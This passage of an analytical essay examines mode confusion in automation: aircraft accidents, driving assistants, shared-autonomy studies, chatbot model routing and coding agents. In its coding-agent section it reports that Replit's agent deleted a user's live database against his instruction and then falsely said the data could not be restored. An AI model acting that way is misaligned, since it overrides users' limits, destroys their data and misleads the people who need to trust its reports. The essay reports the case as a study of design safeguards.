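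The second MAX crash shows that knowing about the automation may not be enough to prevent an accident. By the time Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, Boeing had told airlines about MCAS. The crew cut power to the stabiliser motor but were flying too fast to move the stabiliser by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died. Pilots' not being told about MCAS made the first crash more likely, but the system was dangerous even to pilots who knew about it, because it relied on one sensor and kept pushing the nose down when that sensor was wrong.

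Airlines, like pilots, can hold on to false beliefs. The aircraft's flight data from 2013 until the Sriwijaya crash showed seven other occasions when the thrust levers had moved out of alignment. According to Satcom Guru, the stuck lever came free on its own in five of them and neither pilot noticed. In the other two, the pilots dealt with the problem but did not report it. One of these pilots was later the captain of the flight that crashed.

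Engineers did receive other complaints about the autothrottle. They often cleaned its electrical contacts, ran its built-in test and stopped when the test found no faults. Each safe flight made the aircraft seem in better condition than it was, and without a report of split levers, the engineers had no reason to examine the mechanical parts that were causing the trouble.

### An assistant that silently repairs mistaken commands

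In these cases the automation mostly compensated for faulty equipment, but it can hide the operator's own mistake in the same way. On 6 September 2023, the captain of a Virgin Australia Boeing 737 meant to unlock the cockpit door but looked away while reaching for the switch and grabbed the rudder trim control instead. The captain turned it fully left and held it there, waiting for the door to open.

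Both pilots felt the aircraft lurch. They checked their instruments and saw nothing abnormal because the autopilot was already countering the rudder, so the captain kept holding the control. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report *In-flight upset involving Boeing 737-8FE, VH-YQR* (2024) found that the autopilot reached its limit after five seconds. The captain let go after about eight seconds, but the aircraft banked to 42 degrees before the first officer stopped the roll.

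Without the autopilot, the aircraft would have begun to turn and roll sooner, and the captain might have realised that the lurch was related to the switch. The autopilot's compensation removed that evidence while both pilots were looking for it.

An assistant that works out what an operator meant can make the result match her expectation every time she makes a mistake. Reddy and colleagues' software is designed to do this by carrying out whichever action comes closest to the result a person expected. Suppose the three-state car silently keeps steering whenever its driver nudges the wheel and seems to want help. Each time it does, she has more reason to think that nudges are harmless.

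Suppose she initially thinks a nudge is equally likely to cancel the steering or leave it on, and that she would notice a cancellation four times out of five. After one nudge with no visible effect, she should be 83% sure that nudges leave the steering on. This rises to 96% after two and 99% after three. Each repair gives her more evidence that nudges leave the steering on, but this is true only while the assistant can make the repair.

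If one bad experience is enough to teach her the real rule, silent repair may only postpone that experience. Without repair, she would probably learn the rule on an ordinary road, whereas with repair she would learn it in a situation where the assistant can't help, such as on a bend with worn lane markings. Suppose learning the rule carries a 1% chance of a crash on the ordinary road and a 10% chance on the bend. Silent repair is then safer only if the chance that she ever nudges the wheel on such a bend is below one in ten.

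Someone who rents the car for a weekend may well be below that threshold, in which case silent repair would be better for her. An owner who drives it every day for years probably isn't. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones for a driving assistant. Even so, a short trial could make silent repair look better than it is, because the trial would count the mistakes that the assistant repaired and end before most drivers reached the bend.

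### Where compensation saves lives

Electronic stability control is the best argument for silent compensation. It compares the direction the driver is steering with how the car is actually turning. If the car starts to skid, the system brakes individual wheels and may reduce engine power to correct its direction. The driver doesn't have to ask for this, or even know the car has begun to skid.

In 2010 the IIHS estimated that stability control cut the risk of a fatal single-vehicle crash by 49% and of a fatal multiple-vehicle crash by 20%. An earlier NHTSA study found that fatal single-vehicle crashes fell by 36% for cars and 63% for SUVs, pickups and vans.

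Drivers whose cars hardly ever skid because of stability control may also come to believe that the road has more grip than it does, and some may drive faster as a result. But the crash figures come from real-world driving, so they already include any harm of this kind, and the benefit was much larger than that harm.

A system that corrects a driver's mistakes won't necessarily reduce deaths. Anti-lock brakes stop the wheels from locking when a driver brakes too hard. In a 2009 study, NHTSA found that they prevented some fatal collisions with pedestrians and with other vehicles on wet roads, but that fatal crashes in which cars ran off the road increased. Although the brakes worked as designed, their overall effect on fatal crashes was close to zero, far less than their designers had hoped. Crashes overall did become less common.

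Flight envelope protection, the general name for limits like those on Airbus and Boeing airliners, also has a good record. Airbus's accident statistics show far fewer fatal losses of control per flight in airliners with these protections than in the previous generation. The newer aircraft have other advantages too, so the protections don't explain the whole difference, but they clearly helped in some cases. When an Airbus A320 lost thrust in both engines over New York in 2009, its captain could pull the stick all the way back without stalling the aircraft before landing on the Hudson River. All 155 people survived. But the software also softened his last attempts to raise the nose.

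Stability control usually has to work for only seconds, until the skid ends, whereas the 747's autopilot had to compensate for a failed engine that would keep pulling the aircraft sideways until someone dealt with it. The autopilot could hold the wings level for a while but could not solve the problem, so the crew needed to know about it.

Stability control also takes its goal from the driver's steering. If she then steers the other way, it helps her do that. At Nagoya the autopilot's goal was a climb that the first officer didn't want, and his input didn't change that goal.

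The driver also loses little by not knowing that stability control is working, because she can't brake one wheel at a time herself. If the skid is too severe for the system, she still has roughly the problem she would have had without it. The 747's captain, however, could have used the rudder. Because the autopilot didn't alert him, he had less reason to do so while the aircraft was still easy to control.

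MCAS shows that automation designed to intervene briefly and rarely can still be dangerous. Much like stability control, it was supposed to act only in unusual conditions. But one faulty sensor could trigger it in normal flight, and it could keep acting until the pilots could no longer counteract it.

The pilot flying Air France flight 447 may have relied on envelope protection that had dropped out. In 2009, ice blocked the Airbus A330's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the computers stopped protecting the aircraft against stalling. The pilot held the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators raised the possibility that he believed the aircraft could not stall, but they could not establish this. Confusion over the airspeed and the alarms may explain his actions just as well.

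### Compensating without hiding the problem

An automated system that is making unusually large corrections should make that visible. In the 747, the Sriwijaya 737 and the Virgin Australia 737, the control wheel turned as the autopilot compensated, but none of the crews recognised the problem from the wheel in time. The corrections should therefore be shown where the operator is already looking, in a form that can't be mistaken for something else, such as the message "Holding 20 degrees left against a pull to the right".

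Some 737s have an alert that comes close to this. When the autopilot has used 75% of its available roll control, the words ROLL/YAW ASYMMETRY appear on the main flight display, and the bank pointer gets an amber outline. At 100%, the alert changes to ROLL AUTHORITY, with a spoken warning. Seven of Virgin Australia's 737s had this system, but the one in the door-switch incident did not.

The alert also shows the value of warning before the assistant reaches its limit. The time it gives the operator is

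warning time = (limit − level at which the alert sounds) ÷ rate at which the effort is growing.

In the earlier example, an alert at 7.5 units would give the operator 2.5 seconds before the assistant reached its limit of 10, but only about 0.6 seconds if the disturbance grew four times as fast. An alert set at a fixed percentage of the limit therefore works best when a problem develops slowly. On China Airlines 006, the autopilot passed 75% of its limit at least half a minute before reaching it, and more than a minute and a half before the captain disconnected the autopilot. In the door-switch incident, where the build-up took five seconds, the same alert would probably have come only a second or so before the limit.

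An alert that mentioned yaw might still have led the crew to the rudder sooner. After the first officer took over, the crew at first suspected an engine problem, and he had to hold the wheel well to the right to keep the wings level. They did not begin to correct the rudder trim until 72 seconds after the captain first turned it. The ATSB describes the alert but gives no test of how well it works, so its benefit here is a reasonable guess.

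For problems that develop faster, designers could base the warning on time instead of effort, for example by sounding it whenever the assistant is on course to reach its limit within five seconds. This would cause more false alarms, since a brief gust could look like the start of a serious problem.

The warning also has to work when other things have failed. The Sriwijaya aircraft had a monitor meant to disconnect the autothrottle when thrust became dangerously uneven. It relied partly on the position of the spoilers, panels on the wings that help the aircraft roll. FlightGlobal reports that investigators believe a wrong spoiler signal kept the monitor from working as designed, and according to Satcom Guru it acted about 30 seconds late. The airline had never checked the sensor's alignment because no event had required it. A protective system that rarely activates can break without anyone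 noticing, so it needs regular tests.

When the operator has to take over, the assistant should hand over gradually if it can. The 747's autopilot had been holding the wheel far to the left, and the wheel returned to the centre within a few seconds of the autopilot's disconnection. The captain had to take control of an aircraft already banked at 64 degrees while working out what was wrong. Boeing's training had recommended a more gradual handover after an engine failure, in which the pilot uses the rudder to bring the wheel close to the centre, keeps a firm hold on the wheel, and only then disconnects the autopilot.

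An assistant could ease the transfer of control by showing how much force the operator will need and reducing its own share as she increases hers. The accidents support this idea only indirectly, because they show the harm a sudden transfer can do but don't test a gradual one. A gradual transfer also requires early warning, since an assistant at its limit has no spare capacity to ease the transition.

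A gradual handover is wrong when the operator is already working against the assistant. At Nagoya, the autopilot should have stopped moving the stabiliser as soon as the first officer pushed hard against it, which Airbus's modification was meant to ensure. The crew also needed to know how far the stabiliser had already moved, because switching off the autopilot would not move it back.

Finally, an assistant should not keep repairing the same mistake without telling anyone. A single silent repair may be the best response to an emergency, but repeated repairs of the same mistake are evidence of a false belief or a broken part, and often only the assistant has detected them all. It can count the repairs and, once the immediate danger has passed, tell the operator what it did and when it won't be able to correct the mistake. If the cause may be mechanical, maintenance staff need the count too.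 After the crash, Sriwijaya Air began checking its flight data for uneven thrust, which could have revealed the earlier splits without relying on pilots to notice and report them.

The redesigned MCAS follows a stricter version of the same rule. It compares two sensors and does not act if they disagree. It pushes the nose down only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and pilots can always counter the push with the control column. Because the push doesn't repeat, they can still handle a wrong correction even if they misunderstand what is happening. Pilots now learn about the system in training.

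## Correcting the operator's belief

A driver can still believe her car is steering itself after it has signaled that it no longer is. She may not notice the message, or she may notice it without understanding what it means for her. In *A Summary of Results from Technologies for Aircraft State Awareness Safety Enhancement*, Feary, Mumaw and Billman examined where alerting failed in 28 accidents and incidents, all involving basic hazards such as low speed or an approaching stall. In 20, either there was no alert or the pilot didn't notice it. In seven others, the pilots noticed something but misunderstood it or didn't connect it with the right action.

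There are no public figures on how often such alerts succeed, so a designer can learn from these cases where alerts fail but not how often. Making an alert loud is also not enough. In five of the cases, the pilot seemed unable to take in a ground-proximity alarm that was sounding loudly and repeatedly.

### Signals that don't need a glance

A mode label is much easier to miss than an alarm. Sarter points out in *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* that pilots have to look straight at a label to read it, so they must check their displays one after another. When the aircraft changes mode without a command, pilots have no particular reason to look at the label just then.

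Pilots also have to interpret the labels. On a Boeing 777, an autothrottle label of SPD means the automation is controlling the speed. If the label reads anything else, the autopilot may be controlling the speed by raising and lowering the nose, so the pilot has to check a second label and confirm that the autopilot is engaged. Some experimental displays show this more directly, with a green border around the speed whenever the automation is controlling it.

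Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000) describes a 1999 experiment in which Aaron Sklar and Nadine Sarter used a buzz on the wrist to alert pilots to mode changes. Twenty-one flight instructors flew a simulator while its automation changed modes by itself. A third of them had only visual cues, a third had only the buzz, and a third had both. The instructors with only visual cues noticed 83% of the changes, and the other two groups noticed nearly all of them. The buzz also helped instructors notice changes faster, by about a second for most events and about three seconds in one case.

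The advantage was greatest when the pilots were busiest, and the buzz didn't make them worse at flying or at spotting other aircraft. Its location, on the inner or outer wrist, also indicated which of two kinds of mode change had occurred, and pilots confused the two in only seven of 168 cases.

Each group had only seven people. Detecting mode changes was part of their task, so they were probably more alert to them than a crew would be midway through an ocean crossing. They sometimes missed a buzz on an arm that was busy with the controls. The pilots in the 747 experiment also would not have learned what VNAV ALT meant from a buzz.

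Sarter's group also tested coloured signals at the edge of the pilot's vision. Pilots almost never mistook one kind of change for another, but under heavy workload they missed many changes. A later experiment suggested that such signals go unnoticed against a moving background of similar colours, such as a modern cockpit display.

A design can also let operators feel which mode they are in. *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback* (Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton, 1992) studied a text editor in which the same keys either typed text or moved around the document. A visual signal reduced mode errors, but a foot pedal for changing mode reduced them more. In a second experiment, a pedal that people had to hold down worked better than one that stayed down by itself. This suggests that the pedal helped because people are unlikely to forget the mode while they are holding a pedal down.

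That works for modes the operator chooses. It would suit a car that steers only while the driver holds a switch, but she can't tell from holding the switch that the lane markings have worn away.

### Showing what the aircraft will do next

Boeing research cited by the Flight Safety Foundation (2008) found that some pilots wrongly assume every vertical navigation mode takes its target altitude from the programmed flight plan. A more noticeable mode label wouldn't correct that belief.

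Mumaw (2021), in *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion*, proposes an "interpreter" display that shows pilots in simple graphical form what the automation is doing and what it will do next, so they don't have to predict it themselves. In the 747 experiment, such a display could have shown the aircraft's path continuing level past the point where the pilots expected it to descend.

The first approach was to redesign the cockpit interface. Several prototypes have reduced pilots' confusion and errors, but Mumaw says that the interfaces in even the newest airliners have changed little, for economic reasons. Manufacturers want pilots to be able to move between versions of an aircraft without a new licence, and a redesign costs more in training and may not get certified. A display that airlines can add to existing cockpits avoids some of these problems.

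NASA has tested similar ideas in simulators. *Increasing Pilots Understanding of Future Automation State* describes a system that uses the current state of the automation to predict and draw the aircraft's path over the next five minutes. *Evaluation of Onboard System State and Path Awareness Technologies During Transport Operations* (Etherington, Kramer and colleagues, 2020) used guided discussion and pilots' comments to compare a display called "Automation Does What?" with a cockpit modelled on the Boeing 787. Pilots can judge well whether a display is readable, but they are less able to judge whether it would have helped them notice a mistake they didn't know they were making.

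The case for showing predictions is still strong, because a prediction can correct several kinds of false belief at once. A driver who sees "Steering will stop in 4 seconds" doesn't need to know which mode is active, what the mode does or why worn lane markings matter.

### False and frequent alarms

An assistant that warns its operator about every possible misunderstanding will give mostly false warnings, even if it is good at detecting misunderstandings. Suppose it checks a driver's beliefs and she is wrong in 1% of the checks. It catches 90% of her mistakes and gives a false warning in 5% of the checks when she is right. In 10,000 checks, it gives 90 correct warnings and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of its warnings are correct, and she could reasonably start ignoring them.

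Better timing, like better detection, would make more of the warnings correct. Suppose the assistant checks whether the operator is wrong about the mode only when it has just changed mode and she hasn't looked at the display, and that she is wrong in 20% of those cases. With the same detector, 82% of the warnings would then be correct.

Another approach is to use "likelihood alarms", which Sarter describes as signalling that a failure is possible, probable or certain. Under heavy workload, these are better than on/off alarms at helping people decide whether to interrupt what they are doing. For the driver, a faint vibration could mean that steering may stop soon, and a strong one could mean that it has stopped.

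Even a correct warning interrupts what the operator is doing. Sarter cites a 1999 study by McFarlane that compared ways of interrupting people. Immediate interruptions got a prompt response but caused more errors in the interrupted task. When people could choose when to respond, they did their continuous task more accurately but risked responding too late. This suggests that a car should warn the driver immediately when its automated steering is about to stop, and explain why once the driver has time.

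### Training, and how long it lasts

Training can correct an operator's belief before the operator has to act on it. In a 2020 simulator study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, John Gaspar and colleagues compared drivers with strong and weak mental models of adaptive cruise control. Drivers with strong models responded faster when the system encountered situations it couldn't handle, so a better mental model can improve driving as well as test scores.

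Ebnali, Lamb and Fathi (2020), in *Familiarization tours for first-time users of highly automated cars*, tested the effects of an hour of training. They divided 84 people into four equal groups. One group had no training, one watched a video and read explanations, and two practised in virtual reality, one with a game controller and the other with a steering wheel and pedals. Everyone then watched a nature documentary while riding in a simulated self-driving car. When a stopped car blocked the lane, the automation gave them ten seconds to take over.

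| Training | Knowledge test | First critical takeover |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 4.6 seconds |
| Video | 46% | 3.7 seconds |
| Virtual reality, game controller | 63% | 2.9 seconds |
| Virtual reality, wheel and pedals | 66% | 2.8 seconds |

Only the group that practised with a wheel and pedals also held its lane more steadily after the first takeover. By the second takeover, the groups' response times no longer differed significantly.

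Training is still worthwhile even though untrained drivers caught up after one attempt, because on a real road the first attempt is the dangerous one, and it may come after months of uneventful driving. Training lets drivers make their first mistake in a simulator. The experiment is less informative about mode confusion, because a voice told the drivers to take over, so they didn't have to notice for themselves that the automation could no longer handle the situation.

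All of this took place in one session, so it can't show whether the training lasts. In *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control in relation to initial information*, Beggiato and Krems (2013) followed 51 people through three simulator drives over six weeks. One group had read a correct description of the system, another a description that left out its problems, and the third a description that included problems that never occurred. With use, all three groups' mental models moved towards the correct description, but problems that people had read about and didn't encounter tended to disappear from those models.

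For the third group that was an improvement, since those problems weren't real. But drivers may also forget a real limit that they rarely reach, much as Javaux's pilots forgot rare exceptions. An assistant could compensate by repeating a rule when it is about to matter. For example, if a driver hasn't made a firm turn for months, it could remind her that doing so cancels the steering.

The drivers who hadn't heard about the problems lost trust in the system as they ran into them, and didn't regain it. Those who knew about the problems in advance trusted the system steadily more over time. So a carmaker that hides its system's limits to attract drivers may put them off instead.

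### Showing what the assistant has inferred

An assistant that acts on a guess about what its operator wants can display that guess. In *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues had people guide a robot arm towards one of several objects while the robot estimated which one they wanted. In half the trials, a screen showed the robot's current estimate for each object as a percentage. The 25 online participants and the ten who used a real arm both gave the robot significantly less input when they could see the percentages.

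Hoegerman and colleagues conclude that people let go when they see that the robot is right and step in when they see that it is wrong. Their statistics for these studies are totals of input, which are better evidence that people let go than that they step in.

If people behave this way, letting go becomes evidence. The researchers therefore changed the robot's model of how a person weighs an action:

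cost = change in distance to the goal + b × effort

Here b is the probability the robot displays for that goal. When the display shows 80% for the fork, a person who wants the fork has little reason to keep pushing the joystick, so if she stops, the robot raises its probability for the fork. In a further test, 12 people did three kitchen tasks and needed to give significantly less input on each when the robot used this rule.

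Treating silence as agreement assumes that the operator has read the display. Under this rule, a driver who lets go of the wheel because she never saw the steering icon turn grey would count as agreeing with what the icon showed. An assistant should count silence as agreement only if it has some evidence that the operator received the message.

### Choosing which beliefs to correct

Chen, Fong and Soh (2022), in *MIRROR*, tested whether an assistant should correct everything its operator doesn't know. Their assistant helps someone drive in fog by highlighting cars on a display or describing them aloud. It first learns to drive by itself, then assumes that the person drives as it does apart from a few differences that it learns from her driving, such as how far she can see. To decide what to tell her, it simulates what she would do with and without each message and looks for the messages that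 maximise

expected total of (driving reward − cost of communicating).

A second version chose the messages that brought the driver's beliefs about the traffic closest to its own estimate, whether or not those messages would change her driving.

Twenty-one people each drove 24 rounds on a simulated highway. The selective assistant led to significantly fewer collisions than a third assistant, which used a cruder model of the driver. The belief-matching assistant communicated more than five times as much as the selective one, with no significant benefit to driving. It kept telling people that there was no car behind them, and participants called it "too talkative".

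Participants also did better with the selective assistant than without help, but that comparison is less reliable because everyone drove the unassisted rounds first, with less practice. The comparison between assistants is fair because their order varied.

Fourteen of the 21 preferred the selective assistant, and 18 would have chosen it for a drive of more than an hour. But some people couldn't tell whether a quiet assistant had found nothing wrong or had stopped working, and one felt "annoyed and safe at the same time" with the assistant that spoke more often. A small, steady sign that the assistant is working might reassure people without a stream of messages.

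These messages were about other cars, but the principle also applies to beliefs about the assistant. The main risk is planning only a few seconds ahead, which leaves out the later harm from a false belief (c in the nudge calculation).

### A false picture that produces a true belief

Reddy, Levine and Dragan, in *Assisted Perception*, describe the software that exaggerated the tilt indicator in Lunar Lander. It shows the person whichever observation minimises

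D( the assistant's belief about the current state ‖ the person's predicted belief after seeing the observation ).

As before, D measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The software doesn't need information about the person's goal, because it is designed only to give her an accurate picture and leave the decision to her. It learns how she misreads things from tasks where her goal becomes known afterwards.

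The same 12 people did four tasks, one of which was Lunar Lander. In a driving game, the video froze intermittently and the software replaced the frozen picture with a prediction of the current one. Players stayed on the road much better (p < 0.001). In a navigation task, people had to work out where they were from descriptions of nearby objects, some of which were missing from their map. The software learned not to mention the missing ones, and people reached their goals faster. In the fourth task, the software chose which rows of a handwritten digit to reveal first, so that people could recognise the digit sooner.

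Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure what the participants believed, so the improvement may have had another cause. They could measure beliefs in a simulated user navigating a house. With help, the probability that this user assigned to its true location rose from roughly 18% to 49%, and the user always reached its goal, compared with 73% of the time without help.

Whether this corrects people or manipulates them depends on the task. The navigation and digit tasks only involved choosing which true information to show people first, as a good teacher does, but the lander and driving tasks involved showing them something false.

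Suppose a player reads every tilt as 80% of what the indicator shows. When the craft tilts by 8 degrees, the software shows 10, so she believes the tilt is 8. This corrects her belief about the craft by leaving her with the false belief that the indicator is accurate. If she gradually learns to read the indicator properly, she will believe the tilt is 10 degrees when it is 8, until the software adjusts. If she moves to a craft without the software, her old error will return, and nothing will have warned her that she had it.

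There is a reasonable defence of the exaggerated indicator. People already accept instruments that distort, such as curved car mirrors, because they give a useful view and come with a warning. The player also keeps her own goal and makes her own decisions, unlike the people whom Losey and Sadigh's robot tricked into doing more work. She would probably still want the indicator if she knew that it exaggerated small tilts to make them easier to notice.

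Designers could therefore ask whether the method would still work, and whether the operator would still accept it, if she knew about it. The exaggerated tilt probably passes this test. The predicted video is riskier even with her consent, because when the prediction is wrong, she is steering along a road that isn't there and can't tell this from the picture.

The teaching robot in the study by Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues also exaggerated, but its exaggeration was meant to become unnecessary. In all but one of the simulated settings, the robot stopped intervening once the person's mental model was accurate enough. This approach is better for correcting a belief about the assistant, because the person can eventually manage without the exaggeration.

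### Conversational assistants

People who use a language model can't watch what an aircraft does, as pilots can, so they often judge the model's reliability from the way it writes. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people models' answers to factual questions, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the answers' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

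The researchers then changed the wording of the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, as measured by its internal probabilities. People's estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is encouraging because the new wording corrected a belief about what the assistant can handle without training people or adding an alert. However, the method works only as well as the model's confidence tracks its accuracy, and a confidently wrong model would mislead people more persuasively.

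Users can also be wrong about which model is answering. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began choosing automatically between a fast model and a slower one that reasons at length. Soon after the launch, the switching mechanism failed for part of a day, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". People who thought they were testing the new model at its best were judging it by answers from the wrong model. Altman promised to make it clearer which model was answering.

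In September 2025 users noticed another kind of switch. ChatGPT could pass a message to a different model when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional subjects, even if the user had selected GPT-4o. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, said that the switch applied to single messages and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

This is an indirect mode change, because the user didn't command the switch. An answer available on request helps only people who already suspect a change. But a notice at every switch would annoy the many users who don't mind which model replies. A notice makes most sense when the user has explicitly chosen a model and isn't getting it.

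### Coding agents: what they may do and what they have done

Coding agents write and run software on a user's behalf, so a false belief about one can do damage quickly. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's agent and had told it to make no further changes. It deleted his live database anyway, then told him the data couldn't be restored, which was untrue.

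Lemkin expected his instruction to limit what the agent could do, as a permission would, but an instruction only influences an agent. In a chat window the two can look alike. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones and by working on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Those changes make the user's belief true, which is more dependable here than explaining to every user that an instruction may fail.

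Asking for permission before each action can keep users informed, but they may stop paying attention to frequent requests, as people do with frequent alarms. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, so the figure doesn't prove that people weren't reading them. But someone who has approved dozens of harmless commands in a row has little reason to study the next one.

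Anthropic has tried two ways to reduce how often its agent asks users for permission. One is a sandbox, which sets fixed limits on the files and network connections the agent can use. It cut permission requests by 84% in the company's internal use. The other is an automatic mode, introduced in 2026, in which a separate classifier decides which actions can go ahead without the user's approval. Users can learn the sandbox's limits, but a classifier's decisions are harder to predict, so a user may believe that the agent will stop and ask about something when it won't.

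Users also need an accurate account of what the agent has done, and Lemkin's experience shows why the agent's own summary isn't enough. The software around the agent can keep a separate record of which files changed, which commands ran and whether the tests passed. If that record appears beside the summary, the user can catch a false statement without first suspecting one.

### When to speak

The best time to correct an operator's mistaken belief is before the input takes effect. A car can measure how hard the driver is turning the wheel, so it can make the wheel vibrate as she approaches the force that will turn off automated steering. She can then ease off or keep turning. The warning must not block or delay her input, because she may be swerving around something. When a delay would do little harm, as when someone asks an assistant to delete a folder, the assistant should ask for confirmation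 and wait for an answer.

The system should correct an operator's mistaken belief only when the belief affects what she will do next, or when she will need the correct information later and has time to take it in now. For example, if a driver wrongly thinks steering assistance is on, the car doesn't need to alert her while she is parking by hand, but it must alert her if she is approaching a bend.

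The message should describe what will happen, since the name of a mode helps only people who already understand the mode:

| Situation | Message that names a state | Message that says what will happen |
|---|---|---|
| Lane markings are about to end | Lane centring: standby | The car will stop steering in 4 seconds |
| Speed control is on before a sharp bend | Cruise active | The car will not slow down for this bend |
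| An agent is about to delete a folder | Run this command? | This will delete 214 files that have no backup |

These rules can conflict. If there is no time to speak before the input takes effect, the car may have to keep steering and wait to explain until the road is straight.

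## Testing whether the confusion has been reduced

Suppose a carmaker makes the wheel of the three-state car vibrate just before a firm turn cancels the automated steering. To judge whether this helps, the carmaker needs to know what drivers believe, but beliefs can't be observed directly. Kurpiers and colleagues (2020), in *Test and Evaluation Methods for Human-Machine Interfaces of Automated Vehicles*, review methods for measuring mode awareness in cars and find no gold standard. They recommend questioning drivers and also observing what they do. *A systematic review of mode awareness measurements for automated driving* distinguishes mode confusion from mode error, and a test needs to cover both.

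### What each measure misses

The quickest method is to ask the driver which mode is active. A wrong answer is good evidence of confusion, but a driver may answer correctly only because the question prompted her to check the display or because she guessed. If there are two possible answers and 75% of drivers choose the right one, perhaps only half of all the drivers knew it and the rest guessed. Asking drivers to rate their own understanding is worse, and Kurpiers and colleagues advise against it because people can't detect their own misconceptions.

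Interviews reveal more, but the researcher has to anticipate every likely misunderstanding. An interview during the drive distracts the driver, and one afterwards relies on her memory. Interviewing her both before and after can change her mental model, because recalling information helps people learn it.

Drivers can instead say what they are thinking as they drive, without a list of questions. *Human machine interface design for continuous support of mode awareness* describes an online simulation that compared displays partly in this way. Information about upcoming changes helped participants understand those changes and didn't overload the participants. This supports displays that show what the car will do next, but people's comments and preferences don't show how they would react on a bend. Kurpiers and colleagues add that telling people to voice every thought may change those thoughts.

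Pausing a simulation to ask what the car will do next is usually better than asking for the name of the mode. A driver who has never heard of "speed only" understands it well enough if she says that the car will run wide unless she steers. However, the pause gives her time to think and a hint that something is about to happen, so a correct prediction doesn't show that she would act on it in traffic.

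Gaze tracking doesn't interrupt the driver, but researchers need to compare her gaze with where she looks when driving manually. Kurpiers and colleagues describe a simulator study by Feldhütter and colleagues in which participants looked at the centre of the road 89% of the time in manual driving and 51% with partial automation. The participants then used conditional automation (Level 3), which lets drivers look away until the car asks them to take over. When they returned to partial automation, they looked at the centre of the road 18% of the time.

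That is alarming, because partial automation requires as much watching as manual driving. The drivers may have confused the two kinds of automation, but they may also have been tired or have come to trust a car that had made no mistakes. A comparison group that used only partial automation would help to separate these explanations.

What drivers do with their spare attention is a similarly limited measure. In the same volume, Forster and colleagues (2020) let 49 people do a task on a screen whenever they felt safe during simulated drives. They did more of the task at Level 3 than at Level 2, which suggests they knew the difference. But they also did more at both levels as they gained experience, and the increase stopped only in the third block of driving, so a test that ended after the first block would have overestimated how much attention they later paid to driving.

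The most direct test is an unannounced mode change or fault. At the end of Feldhütter's study, the car drove straight on at a bend without warning. Only 16% of participants intervened before it began to leave the road, and 29% hadn't intervened by the time it had left the road completely. This test measures whether drivers intervene in time, which is what matters for safety, but a slow response doesn't prove that the driver had a false belief. She may have been inattentive or a poor driver. A quick response doesn't prove that she understood what the car was doing either, since some people keep their hands on the wheel out of habit.

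### A test for the three-state car

A useful test starts with one false belief and gives drivers a chance to act on it.

1. **Choose the belief.** Here it is that the car keeps steering after a firm turn of the wheel.
2. **Create a situation where the belief matters.** A lorry drifts close to the driver's lane, so she is likely to nudge the wheel, and a bend follows a few seconds later. If she knows the steering is off, she should keep hold of the wheel. If she thinks it is on, she may relax her grip. The researchers decide in advance what counts as a failure, such as crossing the lane line, and report how many drivers never made the nudge.
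3. **Assign drivers to the old or new design at random.** If nobody fails with either design, the test has shown nothing about the vibration.
4. **Surprise each driver only once.** After the car has failed to steer round one bend, she will watch for it at the next.
5. **Include experienced users.** They have had time to become complacent, and some will have habits from cars that resume steering by themselves.
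6. **Repeat the test after weeks of use.** The researchers can surprise half of each group on the first day and save the other half for six weeks later, so that nobody meets the surprise twice.
7. **Ask drivers afterwards what they thought the car was doing.** This helps separate a false belief from inattention.

The fourth step rules out some otherwise sensible designs. In *Beyond Overt Reactions*, Ngo, Jayaraman and colleagues (2026) studied how 30 people in a simulated self-driving car reacted to events such as the car playing the wrong music. Each person went through nine scenarios, all of which included something unexpected. This design suits comparing surprise, confusion and frustration, but participants who have learned to expect trouble can't show how an unsuspecting driver would react. Measuring facial expressions would also miss any confusion the driver hasn't noticed.

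Kurpiers and colleagues recommend that each automated stretch last 8 to 10 minutes, which is long enough for participants to get used to the system without becoming too tired. They also recommend testing participants' knowledge before the drive. For the three-state car, testing after the drive would be better, because a question about firm turns could remind drivers of the rule they might otherwise forget.

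### How many drivers the test needs

Suppose 20 drivers try the new design and none is confused. If the true rate of confusion is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)²⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 14%, so the true rate could still be as high as one driver in seven. For n drivers and no failures, the general formula is

95% upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Drivers tested, none confused | The true rate could still be |
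|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one driver fails, the number rises to about 4,700. Thirty drivers making 100 trips each would not be enough, because one person's trips aren't independent and only each driver's first surprise is a fair test.

Small tests can show that a new design is much better than the old one. If 8 of 20 drivers fail with the old design and none of 20 with the new one, a difference that large would arise by chance only about three times in 1,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in confusion from 40% to 10%, researchers need about 32 drivers in each group. They need about 285 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a fall from 5% to 1%.

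The 14% bound applies only to drivers in the situation that the test creates. If a driver nudges the wheel just before a bend on one trip in 500, the bound implies confusion on at most one trip in about 3,600. A million cars making two trips a day could still produce more than 500 cases daily.

Only cars in ordinary use can provide trials on that scale. Drivers using Ford's BlueCruise had covered a billion hands-free miles by autumn 2026 (Dnistran, *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*). A carmaker could send a software change to a random half of its cars first, then compare how often drivers in each half let go of the wheel just after cancelling the automatic steering. A large difference would be good evidence that the change had affected what drivers believed, although letting go doesn't prove that a driver is confused.

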